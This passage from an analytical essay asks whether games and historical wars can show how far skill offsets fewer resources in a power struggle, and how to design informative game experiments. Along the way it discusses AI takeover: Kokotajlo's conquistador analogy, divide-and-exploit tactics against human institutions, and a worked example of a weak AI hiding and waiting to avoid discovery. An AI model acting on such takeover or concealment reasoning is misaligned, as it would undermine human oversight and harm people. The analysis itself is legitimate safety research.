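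Some of the wars in Arreguín-Toft's list fit this argument better than they fit his. Japan beat China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05, and he classifies Japan as the weaker side both times. Both sides used direct strategies in these conventional wars, so Japan didn't win by avoiding battle. These wars are probably the closest historical counterpart to a strong chess player winning with less material, although Japan also had the advantage of fighting much closer to home than Russia did.

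Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a formula during the First World War for calculating how many soldiers good tactics are worth, a number Biddle's argument doesn't provide. Suppose one side has A soldiers who each put enemies out of action at rate a, and the other has B soldiers who do so at rate b. The first army then shrinks at rate bB and the second at rate aA, so aA² − bB² stays constant. The first army wins if aA² is greater than bB². An army half the size of its opponent would thus need soldiers more than four times as effective. If the soldiers fought one against one, as in a narrow pass, they would only need to be more than twice as effective.

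Nobody has shown that real battles follow this exchange rate between skill and numbers. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, reports Biddle's view that neither Lanchester's theory nor the popular rule that an attacker needs three times as many soldiers has empirical support. Biddle also calls the record of forecasts based on how armies use their forces "poor". His theory is therefore better at explaining past battles than at predicting who will win future ones.

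### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A few conquests have ended with a tiny group ruling a huge population, though wars between states rarely end that way. In a post for the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three of these conquests to argue that an AI system might take over the world without starting with overwhelming power.

| Leader | Own soldiers | What they took | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
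| Hernán Cortés | about 500 at first | The Aztec Empire | 1519–1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 at first | The Inca Empire | 1532–1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | 1506–1513 |

Pizarro captured the Inca emperor soon after arriving, but Spain needed four decades to control the whole region. Afonso, the Portuguese commander, wanted strategic ports rather than the empires behind them.

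One objection is that these forces weren't small, because they had local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The Spaniards made up about 1% of Cortés's army, and the two armies may have been about the same size. The battle is therefore poor evidence that 500 people can defeat an empire by fighting well.

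But Cortés had to win those allies first, and afterwards the Spaniards broke their treaties with them and ruled the whole region. Kokotajlo thinks this makes the case more relevant to AI. He imagines one group of humans defeating the rest with the help of AI advisers, who are in control by the end, rather than a war between humans and robots. In Diplomacy, too, a player can take territory with an ally's help and then turn on the ally.

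Other readers think disease explains the conquests. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived with soldiers the Spanish authorities had sent to arrest Cortés, that it struck his allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso succeeded without any epidemic. This shows that disease wasn't the only cause, but Cortés had lost the capital before the epidemic and took it only afterwards, so we can't tell whether he would have won without the disease. Pizarro arrived in Peru during both an epidemic and a civil war, and many historians think the disease helped start the war by killing the previous emperor.

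Technology is the third common explanation. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced horses, steel armour or guns. Kokotajlo accepts that these mattered but doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the conquistadors must also have been better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of conquest. Nobody can test this, and a local group would also have lacked advantages that have little to do with cunning, such as the prestige of representing a distant king. Afonso is a better case for Kokotajlo's view, since some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But the Portuguese had better ships, which matter a great deal for holding ports.

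Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes. He argues that all three men came from the same small part of Europe at about the same time, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later led several hundred men to Florida, and nearly all of them died. To find out how often small forces succeed, one would have to list every such expedition, including the ones that few people remember.

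In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion. He was arguing there against a simplistic model of how a military takeover works. The three conquests are enough to refute the idea that a group must start with more power than everyone else combined in order to take over. They don't show how likely a takeover is, or how big a lead in cunning it would require.

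### The disputes that never became wars

Even a complete list of wars would leave out most conflicts between unequal sides, because the side that expects to lose often concedes without fighting. In March 1939, Czechoslovakia's president gave in to Germany without a war, so the stronger side's victory wouldn't appear on the list. Records of handicap games don't have this gap, because both sides have to play.

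The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how disagreement about who would win can lead to war. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe the stronger state has a 90% chance of winning, it expects to get 80 from a war (90 − 10) and the weaker state expects 0 (10 − 10). Both would accept a deal that gave the stronger state 85 and the weaker state 15. But if the weaker state believes its own chance is 35%, it expects 25 from a war. The two states then want at least 105 between them, more than the land is worth, so no deal can satisfy both. War is therefore more likely when the weaker side is overconfident, or when it has a real advantage that its opponent can't see.

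To see how this distorts the record, imagine 100 disputes between strong and weak states. In 80 of them, the weak state would have a 5% chance of winning a war. In the other 20, it would have a 45% chance because it has mountains to hide in and a loyal population. The weak state concedes in 72 of the first 80 disputes but fights in all of the other 20.

| Weak state's chance in a war | Disputes | Wars | Expected victories for weak states |
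|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 45% | 20 | 20 | 9 |

Weak states win 9.4 of the 28 wars, or 34%. If all 100 disputes led to war, weak states would win 13%. Someone who looked only at the wars would greatly overestimate an average weak state's chances.

The bias can also go the other way, because strong states avoid wars that look too difficult. If they had backed down in all 20 of the harder disputes, only the eight easy wars would remain, and weak states would win 5% of them. The same balance of strength can therefore produce a win rate of 5% or 34%, depending on who backs down. Nobody knows which way the bias goes in Arreguín-Toft's data, or how large it is.

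Selection may also help explain why the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of disputes so badly. A state that everyone can see is much stronger may get what it wants before anyone threatens force. The remaining disputes are those that the visible difference in power didn't settle. Power could then strongly affect who gets what while hardly predicting who wins a dispute, much as komi keeps win rates in Go close to 50% although the first move is valuable.

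### Where games and history agree

Despite these problems, games and history agree on the direction of several effects. Having more resources helps. The stronger side won about 70% of the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, and an extra man usually wins in Nine Men's Morris. Skill can partly make up for having fewer resources, as Japan's victories and the chess handicap games suggest. Results also depend on how each side's methods fare against the other's. The Americans were far better at pitched battles than at fighting guerrillas, just as Stockfish is excellent at ordinary chess but bad at playing without its queen.

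Real wars seem to differ from the games in which side benefits from a long contest. In the gambler's ruin, a long contest favours the player who is better at each round, but in the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, delay favoured the weaker side. One explanation is that players in the gambler's ruin can't quit before one of them has lost everything, whereas a strong state can withdraw when a war is no longer worth fighting. A guerrilla army can therefore lose most of the fights and still win if its opponent gives up first. The wars may also have been long because those weaker sides were unusually hard to beat, in which case their strength partly explains both the delay and their success.

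We can't tell from games or history how much skill makes up for a given lack of resources in a power struggle. Researchers can measure chess players' skill before a handicap game because the players have ratings from thousands of other games. A state fights few wars, often decades apart and with different leaders and weapons. People also tend to judge a state's skill by whether it won, which makes it circular to explain its victories by its skill.

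Resources are hard to measure too. A knight is the same piece in every game of chess, but a thousand soldiers may be worth far more in a mountain pass than in a desert, and allies' soldiers may not fight at all. PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarises a study by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, who argue that a coalition's strength isn't the sum of its members' capabilities because partners may leave the fighting to each other. A simulation in which states simply add up their allies' strength leaves out this possibility.

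## Which features would make a game experiment informative?

One of titotal's readers thought we could learn almost nothing about any important question from the chess games, because the material needed to beat Stockfish has no bearing on what it would take to beat an AGI, but said such an experiment could be valuable in the right environment. Another replied that the games could have come out differently. If Stockfish had kept winning even at an overwhelming disadvantage, that would have been some evidence for Miles's view. Both readers have a point, which leaves open what the right environment would contain.

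Most board games lack seven features of real power struggles. The third column of this table contains judgements, and several entries are disputed.

| Feature | What it stands for | Whom its absence favours | Games that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal starts | Rivals of different sizes | The more skilled side | Handicap chess and Go |
| Resources that grow | Investment and recruitment | The side that starts with more | StarCraft |
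| Three or more parties, no enforceable promises | Alliances and betrayal | The strongest party, or a divided one | Diplomacy, C2C, So Long Sucker |
| Hidden facts and unknown rules | Secrecy, and ignorance of how the world works | Disputed for hidden facts; the slower learner for unknown rules | Stratego and poker (hidden facts), ARC-AGI-3 (unknown rules) |
| Moves nobody listed | Sabotage, bribery, new weapons | The less inventive side | Matrix games |
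| Continuous time | Acting faster than a rival | The slower side | StarCraft |
| Settling, hiding or waiting | Avoiding a fight | The side that is stronger now | Diplomacy and StarCraft, in part |

### Unequal starts and growing resources

An informative experiment should test many handicaps, because each one gives only a single threshold. One reader suggested playing versions of Stockfish with different ratings against each other at every handicap and plotting how often the stronger version wins. The results would depend on how researchers weaken the program. A version that searches less deeply calculates nothing that its opponent doesn't also calculate, whereas one that occasionally makes a random move still plays well the rest of the time. The reader suspected that the stronger version would do much better against the version with the shallower search. Real parties can be weak in either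 way, so the experiment should include both.

The experiment also needs to test a wide range of handicaps, because people imagine very different struggles. titotal describes a rogue AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and faces the world's armies. Another reader asked what would happen if Stockfish had three *extra* queens, since companies may find it easier to give an AI money and machines than intelligence.

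Chess armies almost always shrink, whereas factories and investments can grow. Suppose a large party has 100 units that grow by 5% a year, and a small one has 20 units that grow by 10% because it invests better. The small party catches up after ln 5 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 35 years. A game without growth couldn't show this. But growth can also help the large party, for instance if big factories are more efficient than small ones.

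StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies, has this kind of growth. Diplomacy has only a limited version, because the number of supply centres never changes.

Players should also have to decide how much to commit to a fight. One of titotal's readers pointed out that China's government had far more money than OpenAI but could not match its language models at the time. Another answered that this shows skill beating money only if China had spent more than OpenAI on trying to build them.

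### Allies and secrets

A two-player game between an AI and humanity represents humanity as one player. One reader objected that an AI would face many separate people and institutions, which it could exploit one at a time. On this view, two-player games make humanity look stronger than it is. In other struggles, the two-player format favors the leader because several weaker parties can't combine against it. Researchers could test the effect of dividing one side by having an opponent play against one player with 60 units, then against three players who split the same 60 units and can break their promises to each other.

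titotal thinks secret information favours the more intelligent party. One reader took the opposite view, arguing that no amount of intelligence can work out where every military bunker and nuclear submarine is without data. Both effects are plausible. A good player can infer a lot from a few clues, but can do nothing with clues that don't exist. Researchers could find out which effect is larger in a given game by playing half the games with everything visible.

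Unknown rules are a separate problem from hidden information. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but they know the rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a more direct test of learning unfamiliar rules, because its abstract games come without written instructions. However, players in ARC-AGI-3 don't face a rival trying to learn the rules before they do.

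*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) comes closer in other ways. It tests a system on ten games, including four new ones and five with hidden information. A language model turns a written description of the rules and some sample play into code, which a search program uses to choose moves. The system therefore has to handle new rules, but it receives them in writing.

### Moves that nobody listed

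A losing chess player can't bribe the referee. Two of titotal's readers debated how much moves outside the rules matter, using the example of Operation Bernhard, in which Germany forged British banknotes during the Second World War. The first claimed that the plan nearly destroyed Britain's currency, that the Germans held back from carrying it through, and that existing institutions are easy to bring down. The second replied that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's savings, then issued safer notes. A third reader noted that the article the first reader linked didn't clearly support the claim that the Germans held back.

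A game in which only the attacker can do something unexpected exaggerates the value of surprise, because real defenders can change the rules too.

Matrix games allow such moves, but an umpire has to decide whether they work. Researchers could give each proposal to several umpires who don't know which side the experiment is meant to test, and report how often the umpires disagree. They could also use complicated video games, which often contain bugs that the designers didn't know about. The software decides what happens when a player exploits one, so the results are repeatable, but a bug in a game's physics is only loosely similar to a weakness in a bank.

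### Speed, waiting and hiding

Unlike turn-based games, StarCraft rewards speed, but this means a program may win through quick and precise control of its units rather than better plans. One reader suggested limiting the program to fewer actions than a human can make. If it still wins, its decisions must be better. The reader also thought that skill might matter less under such a limit because fewer plans would be workable. To separate the effects of speed and skill, researchers would need to test skilled and unskilled players at both high and low speeds.

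One of titotal's readers expected a weak but clever party to hide or wait. The reader found many stories of a war with such an AI almost contradictory, because the AI in them follows a worse strategy than a human in its place would choose. titotal's scenario avoids this by assuming that people discover the AI before it is ready, so a lot depends on how likely discovery is. In the earlier example, the small party needs 35 years to catch up. If its rival has a 1% chance of discovering it each year, it has a 70% chance of staying hidden that long (0.99^35). At 5% a year, its chance falls to 17%, so the years of waiting may matter more than the battle.

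Players should also be able to settle instead of fighting. Researchers then have to count the settled games as well as the fights, or their data will have the same selection problem as the record of wars.

No game in the table has all seven features, and a game that did might be as hard to interpret as a wargame. A more useful game would let researchers switch each feature on and off and see how the value of skill changes.

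### Is the world too chaotic for skill to decide?

The reader who compared a struggle for world domination to forecasting the weather a year ahead doubted that skill would decide the struggle. The reader argued that finding the exact best move matters in chess because moving a piece to the wrong square can turn a win into a loss. In the real world, similar actions usually have similar effects, and nobody can carry out a plan perfectly, so only plans with a large margin for error are practical. Resources help because they let a party act more precisely. The reader added that controlling the planet's weather might even take fewer resources than predicting it a year in advance.

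Another reader replied that a better forecaster would still have an advantage at predicting the weather two days ahead. The first reader answered that the imagined contest was only about the forecast for next year. In an election, the first reader said, a very intelligent campaigner also has to plan a year ahead, and is hardly better than anyone else at predicting tomorrow's polls from today's. The campaigner could use intelligence to gain information and money, but this takes time.

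The two-day forecast is more useful than the first reader thinks, because most plans can change. A sailor who can predict only the next two days' weather can still cross an ocean more safely by adjusting course every day. The chaos argument is strongest when a party must commit to a plan and can't revise it.

It also matters whether luck comes in many small pieces or one large one. Suppose the better side gains an average of 0.1 points from each decision, while luck adds or subtracts about 1 point (one standard deviation). If luck follows a bell curve, the better side wins a contest of one decision 54% of the time. Over 100 independent decisions, its expected gain adds up to 10 points. Luck partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only to √100 × 1 = 10 points, and the better side wins 84% of the time.

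If one unpredictable event, such as an epidemic, also shifts the result by about 30 points in either direction, the total effect of luck becomes √(10² + 30²), or about 32 points. The better side's chance of winning then falls to 62%, so skill still helps, but nobody could confidently predict the winner of a single struggle.

The chaos argument is therefore a reason to doubt confident predictions about struggles that depend on a few large accidents. It doesn't show that skill is useless in them, or that skill can't decide struggles with many smaller setbacks. An experiment that varied the number of decisions and the size of the accidents separately would show where the argument starts to apply.

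### Players who can use their skill

The right game can still give misleading results if the players are unsuited to it. Stockfish plays far worse than Leela's odds networks when it starts without a queen. One of titotal's readers pointed out that titotal, an amateur, adapted to this handicap, while Stockfish, a specialist, didn't. Their games therefore tested adaptability as well as whether extra material can make up for less skill. If a future AI adapts better than people do, such games would lead us to underestimate it.

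Both sides should therefore practise the handicap first. But equal training doesn't guarantee equal skill. Tomašev and colleagues used the same training settings for AlphaZero in each chess variant, but had no established programs to compare the results with. They assumed the ten versions were about equally strong, and relied partly on the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to judge their play. A stronger check would be to train each program until its results stop improving.

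Researchers may also want to know how well players do without practice, since a party may get only one attempt at seizing power. Reporting results after different amounts of practice, including none, would cover both practiced and unpracticed players.

The skilled side also has to adjust to its opponent. gwern suggested training a program against opponents of varied skill, so that it could estimate an opponent's strength from the position. A program that starts without its queen and soon wins back a rook is probably facing a weak player, so it can set riskier traps. According to one of titotal's readers, Leela's queen-odds network trained against a model of top human players, so it may be less suited to opponents who make different mistakes.

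Finally, researchers need several kinds of opponents, because strategies can beat one another in cycles, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* describes. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses artificial players that range from one that moves at random to one that imitates a novice and one that searches about five moves ahead. An experiment on power struggles should add human players and an adversary trained to find a program's weaknesses, like the one researchers trained against KataGo.

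Researchers should report results against each kind of opponent separately, because an overall average depends on how many of each kind they happened to include. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* also recommends reporting, with each score, how deeply the program searches, how much training it had and what it knew about the rules. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a program won through skill or through better preparation.

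### Forty-five experiments on one question

Even when a game has suitable features and players, researchers still have to choose its map, number of units and length. In So Long Sucker, such a choice reversed a ranking. A large experiment on a different subject shows how much results can differ between reasonable designs.

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment testing whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one group that competed and one that didn't. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, about 400 to each, so differences between the designs couldn't come from one team recruiting kinder people.

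The teams measured morality in different ways. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those who competed could earn a bonus by exaggerating. In another, participants competed at positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. A third team gave out symbolic medals and then let people raise or lower each other's earnings.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95% interval 0.022 to 0.147). Eight designs showed a harmful effect at the usual 5% threshold, two showed a beneficial one, and the other 35 showed no clear effect.

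Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. When Huber and colleagues analysed all the data in the same way, they estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would *improve* behaviour in about 30% of such designs.

A team that ran one randomly chosen design could expect a result anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. Even with unlimited participants, the range would be −0.415 to 0.246. With a larger sample, the team would learn more about its own design but very little about competition in general. Someone who uses one game to test whether deception wins power struggles has the same problem.

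The teams rated each other's designs, but these ratings explained practically none of the disagreement. Three features that the organisers coded afterwards, such as whether the winner received money, explained at most 6.4% of it.

Some of the spread may come from people dropping out. In four designs, the share who quit differed between the two groups, and the estimated effects were unusually negative. But the results still varied substantially after Huber and colleagues accounted for this. All the designs were short online experiments, so including laboratory and field studies might have increased the spread.

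### Drawing the rules at random

Researchers can deal with this problem by sampling the rules, as a pollster samples voters. They list the details that seem arbitrary, choose a sensible range for each, and draw many combinations.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) did this with 7,100 people. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common fund, which the researchers multiply and divide equally among them. All players gain if everyone pays, but each earns more by keeping their own money. In some versions, players can pay to fine each other.

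To find out whether fines help, the researchers varied 13 other rules, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. They chose 160 combinations spread evenly over the possibilities and ran each one with and without fines. They then tested their predictions on 20 new combinations, running each 8 to 12 times.

Fines raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give, but they also cost money and left groups worse off on average. Depending on the rules, the effect on a group's earnings ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain, relative to what full cooperation would bring. The true range is narrower, because only about a third of the variation reflected real differences between the rules and the rest was chance.

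A statistical model that used the rules, along with the results without fines, explained 53% of the variation in the new games. Averaged forecasts from 53 academics explained 2%, and those from 500 members of the public explained 5%. The test covered only 20 new combinations, so the model's lead over the academics is uncertain, and the 95% interval for that lead just includes zero. Still, the result is encouraging because it shows that people can learn something general from games with conflicting results.

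Chat was by far the most useful feature for making predictions. Longer games made fines work better, but only when players could chat. If Alsobay and colleagues had started from one game without chat and changed one rule at a time, they would have concluded that length didn't matter. Testing the seven features above one at a time could lead to the same kind of mistake. Waiting, for example, may help a weak party only if its resources can grow.

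Software can now generate the variants. *Ludax* (2025) presents a board-game language that can build a new game by repeatedly choosing a random rule from those that fit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 360 playable games made from written descriptions and excludes any that differ from another only in name. This matters because ten near-copies of one game would look like ten independent results. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* has 121 grid games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses.

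These collections make sampling easy, but winning at a hundred variants of noughts and crosses shows very little about alliances. For power struggles, the variants should come from a template that includes the seven features. Researchers also have to be careful about which variants they discard. *Ludax* scores its games partly on strategic depth, and keeping only the deepest games would favour skill from the start.

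Before anyone plays, researchers should state which strategies they will compare, how they will count draws, what ranges they will choose the rules from, and which features they expect to matter. Otherwise, with enough variants, they can nearly always find some that support their view. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, gives similar advice for combining trials. Its handbook also suggests having at least ten trials for each feature that might explain why results differ. After the games, researchers should publish the result for every variant, including those where the strategy they favour failed.

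### Predicting the next variant

An invented example shows how much the spread in scores between game variants matters. Suppose researchers test a strategy in 12 randomly drawn variants, playing 200 games of each and counting draws as half a win. The strategy averages 60%, and its true score has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across variants.

They can calculate two different ranges. The confidence interval shows where the average over all such variants probably lies. The prediction interval shows where the strategy's true score in one new variant probably lies. The calculation has four steps:

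1. Chance affects the score in each variant. With 200 games and a score near 60%, the standard error is about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points. (Draws would make it slightly smaller.)
2. The average over 12 variants has a standard error of √((15² + 3.5²) / 12), or 4.4 points.
3. A 95% interval based on 12 variants uses a multiplier of 2.20, from the t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. The confidence interval is 60 ± 2.20 × 4.4, or about 50% to 70%.
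4. A new variant differs from the average by another 15 points or so. The prediction interval is therefore 60 ± 2.20 × √(15² + 4.4²), or about 26% to 94%.

Although the strategy does well on average, it would have about a 27% chance of losing more than it wins in a new variant. Medical researchers often face the same situation. In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) looked at 479 reviews with a statistically significant average effect and some disagreement between trials. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

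Playing more games of each variant barely helps:

| Variants | Games of each | Interval for the average | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 200 | 50–70% | 26–94% |
| 12 | 20,000 | 50–70% | 26–94% |
| 120 | 20 | 57–63% | 30–90% |

The third experiment needs no more games than the first, but it gives a much better estimate of how well the strategy works on average. It is still hard to predict how well the strategy would work in a new variant, because it really does work much better under some rules than others.

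The only way to narrow the prediction interval much further is to explain the differences. Suppose the strategy does better in longer games. Researchers could then use the length of a new variant to predict its score, and only the unexplained part of the spread would remain. This table shows the prediction interval for a variant with a predicted score of 60%, again using 12 variants of 200 games:

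| Share of the variance explained | Remaining spread | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 26–94% |
| 6%, similar to Huber and colleagues | 14.5 points | 27–93% |
| 53%, similar to Alsobay and colleagues | 10.3 points | 36–84% |
| 89% | 5 points | 48–72% |

In the last row, the calculation is 60 ± 2.20 × √(5² + 1.8²), where 1.8 is the new standard error of the average. The chance that the strategy loses more than it wins falls to about 4%. But the measured features would have to explain 89% of the variance (1 − 5²/15²), far more than in either real experiment. By Cochrane's rule of thumb, twelve variants are barely enough to study one feature, while 120 would be enough for about twelve.

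The example assumes that the researchers know the true spread. In practice, they would have to estimate it, and with 12 variants their estimate could easily be anywhere from about 8 to 21 points. If they got 8, they would report a prediction interval of about 41% to 79%, which would contain only about 80% of new variants. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a method covering 95% of true effects on average can produce a single interval that covers far fewer, especially when the interval is based on few studies.

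The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. A strategy might instead score about 45% in half the variants and 75% in the other half. The average would still be 60% and the spread about 15 points, even though the strategy would never score close to 60%. Publishing the result for every variant would reveal this.

### Is a real struggle one of the variants?

IntHout and colleagues point out that a prediction interval covers only new cases that resemble those in the sample. In the example, it covers another variant drawn from the same template in the same way. A war or a coup isn't drawn from that template, so even an interval of 48% to 72% doesn't apply to one without a further argument.

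Anyone making that argument would have to show, first, that the struggle falls within the range of rules in the experiment. If every variant had between three and seven players who took turns, the results might apply to a slow dispute between five governments, but they wouldn't apply to a contest in which one party acts a thousand times faster than the others. Second, they would have to show that the struggle has no important feature that all the variants lacked. This is harder, because researchers can only vary the rules they have thought of.

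Researchers can partly test whether results transfer by leaving a whole family of games out of their initial experiments. For example, they could measure which features make deception profitable in hundreds of variants of Diplomacy, publish a prediction for StarCraft-like games with several players, and then run those games. If the prediction failed, they would have little reason to trust it for a war. If it succeeded, it would have held across a larger change of rules than most game results are tested against, although both families would still be games designed to be playable.
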